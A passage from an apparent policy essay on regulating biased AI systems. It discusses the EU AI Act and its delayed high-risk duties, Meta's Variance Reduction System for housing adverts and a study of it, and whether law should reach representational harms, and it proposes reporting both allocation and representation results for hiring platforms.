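The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its main duties to uses it classes as high-risk. These include software for university admissions, hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and public benefits, and some uses in policing, border control and the courts. Developers of these systems must examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Unlike Colorado's law, the Act classes software that targets job adverts as high-risk. A general image generator is not on the high-risk list, even if it produces stereotyped pictures of nurses.

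Companies don't have to meet these duties yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

The same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of people from ordinary photographs without their consent. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. This ban on a kind of depiction took effect a year before the duties for hiring software.

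This ban is unusually easy to write because the victim is a particular person and the picture is the violation. Nobody has to show that the picture changed what people think of women or made the victim lose a job. Most representational harms have no identifiable victim. The AI Act comes closer to protecting groups with another ban, on software that infers people's race or sexual orientation from their faces or other biometric data. Such software can reify these groups, but the ban covers only a few traits, and gender is not one of them.

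### Meta's housing adverts

The clearest legal test of an attempt to fix biased software is the Justice Department's housing advert case against Meta, Facebook's owner, which the department filed and settled on the same day in June 2022. The complaint alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact, because Facebook's software used traits such as race and sex to decide who saw housing adverts. Meta paid the maximum penalty of $115,054. It also agreed to stop offering advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

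The system compares the people who have seen an advert with everyone who was eligible to see it. Suppose half the eligible people are women, but women make up only 35% of the first viewers. The system then adjusts the advert's bids in later auctions so that more women see it. It does the same for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the gap to 10 percentage points or less for sex in 91.7% of the housing adverts covered, and for estimated race in 81%. In the example, women would have to make up at least 40% of viewers. Meta also extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

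This corrects an allocation. It doesn't change the pictures in an advert or how Facebook's software interprets them, although Ali and colleagues had found that pictures alone could steer an advert towards men or women. An advert for a family home could still show only white families, as long as enough Black people saw it. The comparison also starts from the advertiser's chosen audience. If a landlord advertises only in a town that is 90% white, the advert counts as balanced when 90% of the people who see it are white.

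Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found problems even with the allocation. The settlement counts views rather than viewers, so showing an advert ten times to one woman counts as much as showing it once to ten women. Meta could also close a gap by showing the advert to fewer men. In tests with real adverts, Meta's system did reduce the gaps, but it raised the cost of reaching each person. Another method the researchers tried reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests the extra expense was avoidable.

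Narayanan still counts the system among the few cases where public pressure and legal action led a company to at least partly fix a discriminatory algorithm. Court supervision was due to end in June 2026. By then, the government had turned against disparate impact, one of the two grounds for its complaint, so it is unlikely to bring another case like this soon.

### Should the law reach representational harm?

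One objection is that regulating depictions restricts free expression. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), xAI claimed that Colorado's 2024 act would make developers give up "objective truth-seeking" and promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice. The state replaced the act before a court ruled on the claim. The act covered decisions such as loans, and the government can regulate a refusal to lend without regulating anyone's opinions. The objection would be much stronger against a law banning stereotyped stories or pictures, because these are plainly forms of expression.

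A law against representational harm would also be vague. A company can calculate an impact ratio before it releases a product, but it can't be sure whether a regulator will decide that a picture lowers a group's standing. Even members of the group may disagree about that. A cautious company might then refuse to depict some groups, which would erase them. The harm would also be hard to prove, because existing tests often fail to measure the harm they are meant to measure and a group's reputation has many causes.

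A law that applies only to decisions may act too late, because people have already lost jobs by the time an impact ratio reveals a problem. If search results lead a thousand employers each to think slightly less of female engineers, perhaps no single employer will treat women differently enough to lose a lawsuit. Such a law also gives people no remedy if a system demeans them but doesn't cause them to lose a job.

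The argument about delay depends on how much depictions affect real decisions, and the evidence for that is still too weak to justify a general ban on stereotypes. It better supports requiring companies to look for the harm. Narrow bans make sense where the prohibited act is clear, as with nudification. For systems that help allocate jobs, loans or housing, regulators could require evidence about depictions without dictating what the depictions should be.

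### Reporting both harms for one system

A regulator could start with a hiring platform that advertises jobs, tests applicants and writes summaries of them for recruiters. The platform would report two results for each stage:

| Stage | Allocation | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| **Advert** | Who saw it, compared with who was eligible | Which groups the pictures show, and in what roles |
| **Skills test** | The share of each group that starts the test and finishes it | Whether disabled applicants say it treated them as equals |
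| **Summary** | Interview rates for each group | Whether the wording changes when only the name does |

The platform should publish the two columns separately, along with its test cases, and have people from the groups concerned judge a sample of the pictures and summaries. It is too early to set a pass mark for the second column, but a regulator could require the company to explain any large difference and say what it will do about it.

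New York could begin auditing how platforms describe people without creating a new kind of institution. Its rules list the calculations that an audit must include "at a minimum", so auditors can already add other tests. But the rules cover software that produces a score, tag, ranking or recommendation, and a written summary may not qualify. The city would probably have to extend its definition to make platforms test their descriptions of people.

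Reporting duties can still face the free-speech objection. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech. A reporting duty would be easier to defend if it covered only hiring software and required facts, such as how often a summary changes with an applicant's name, rather than a position on what counts as demeaning.
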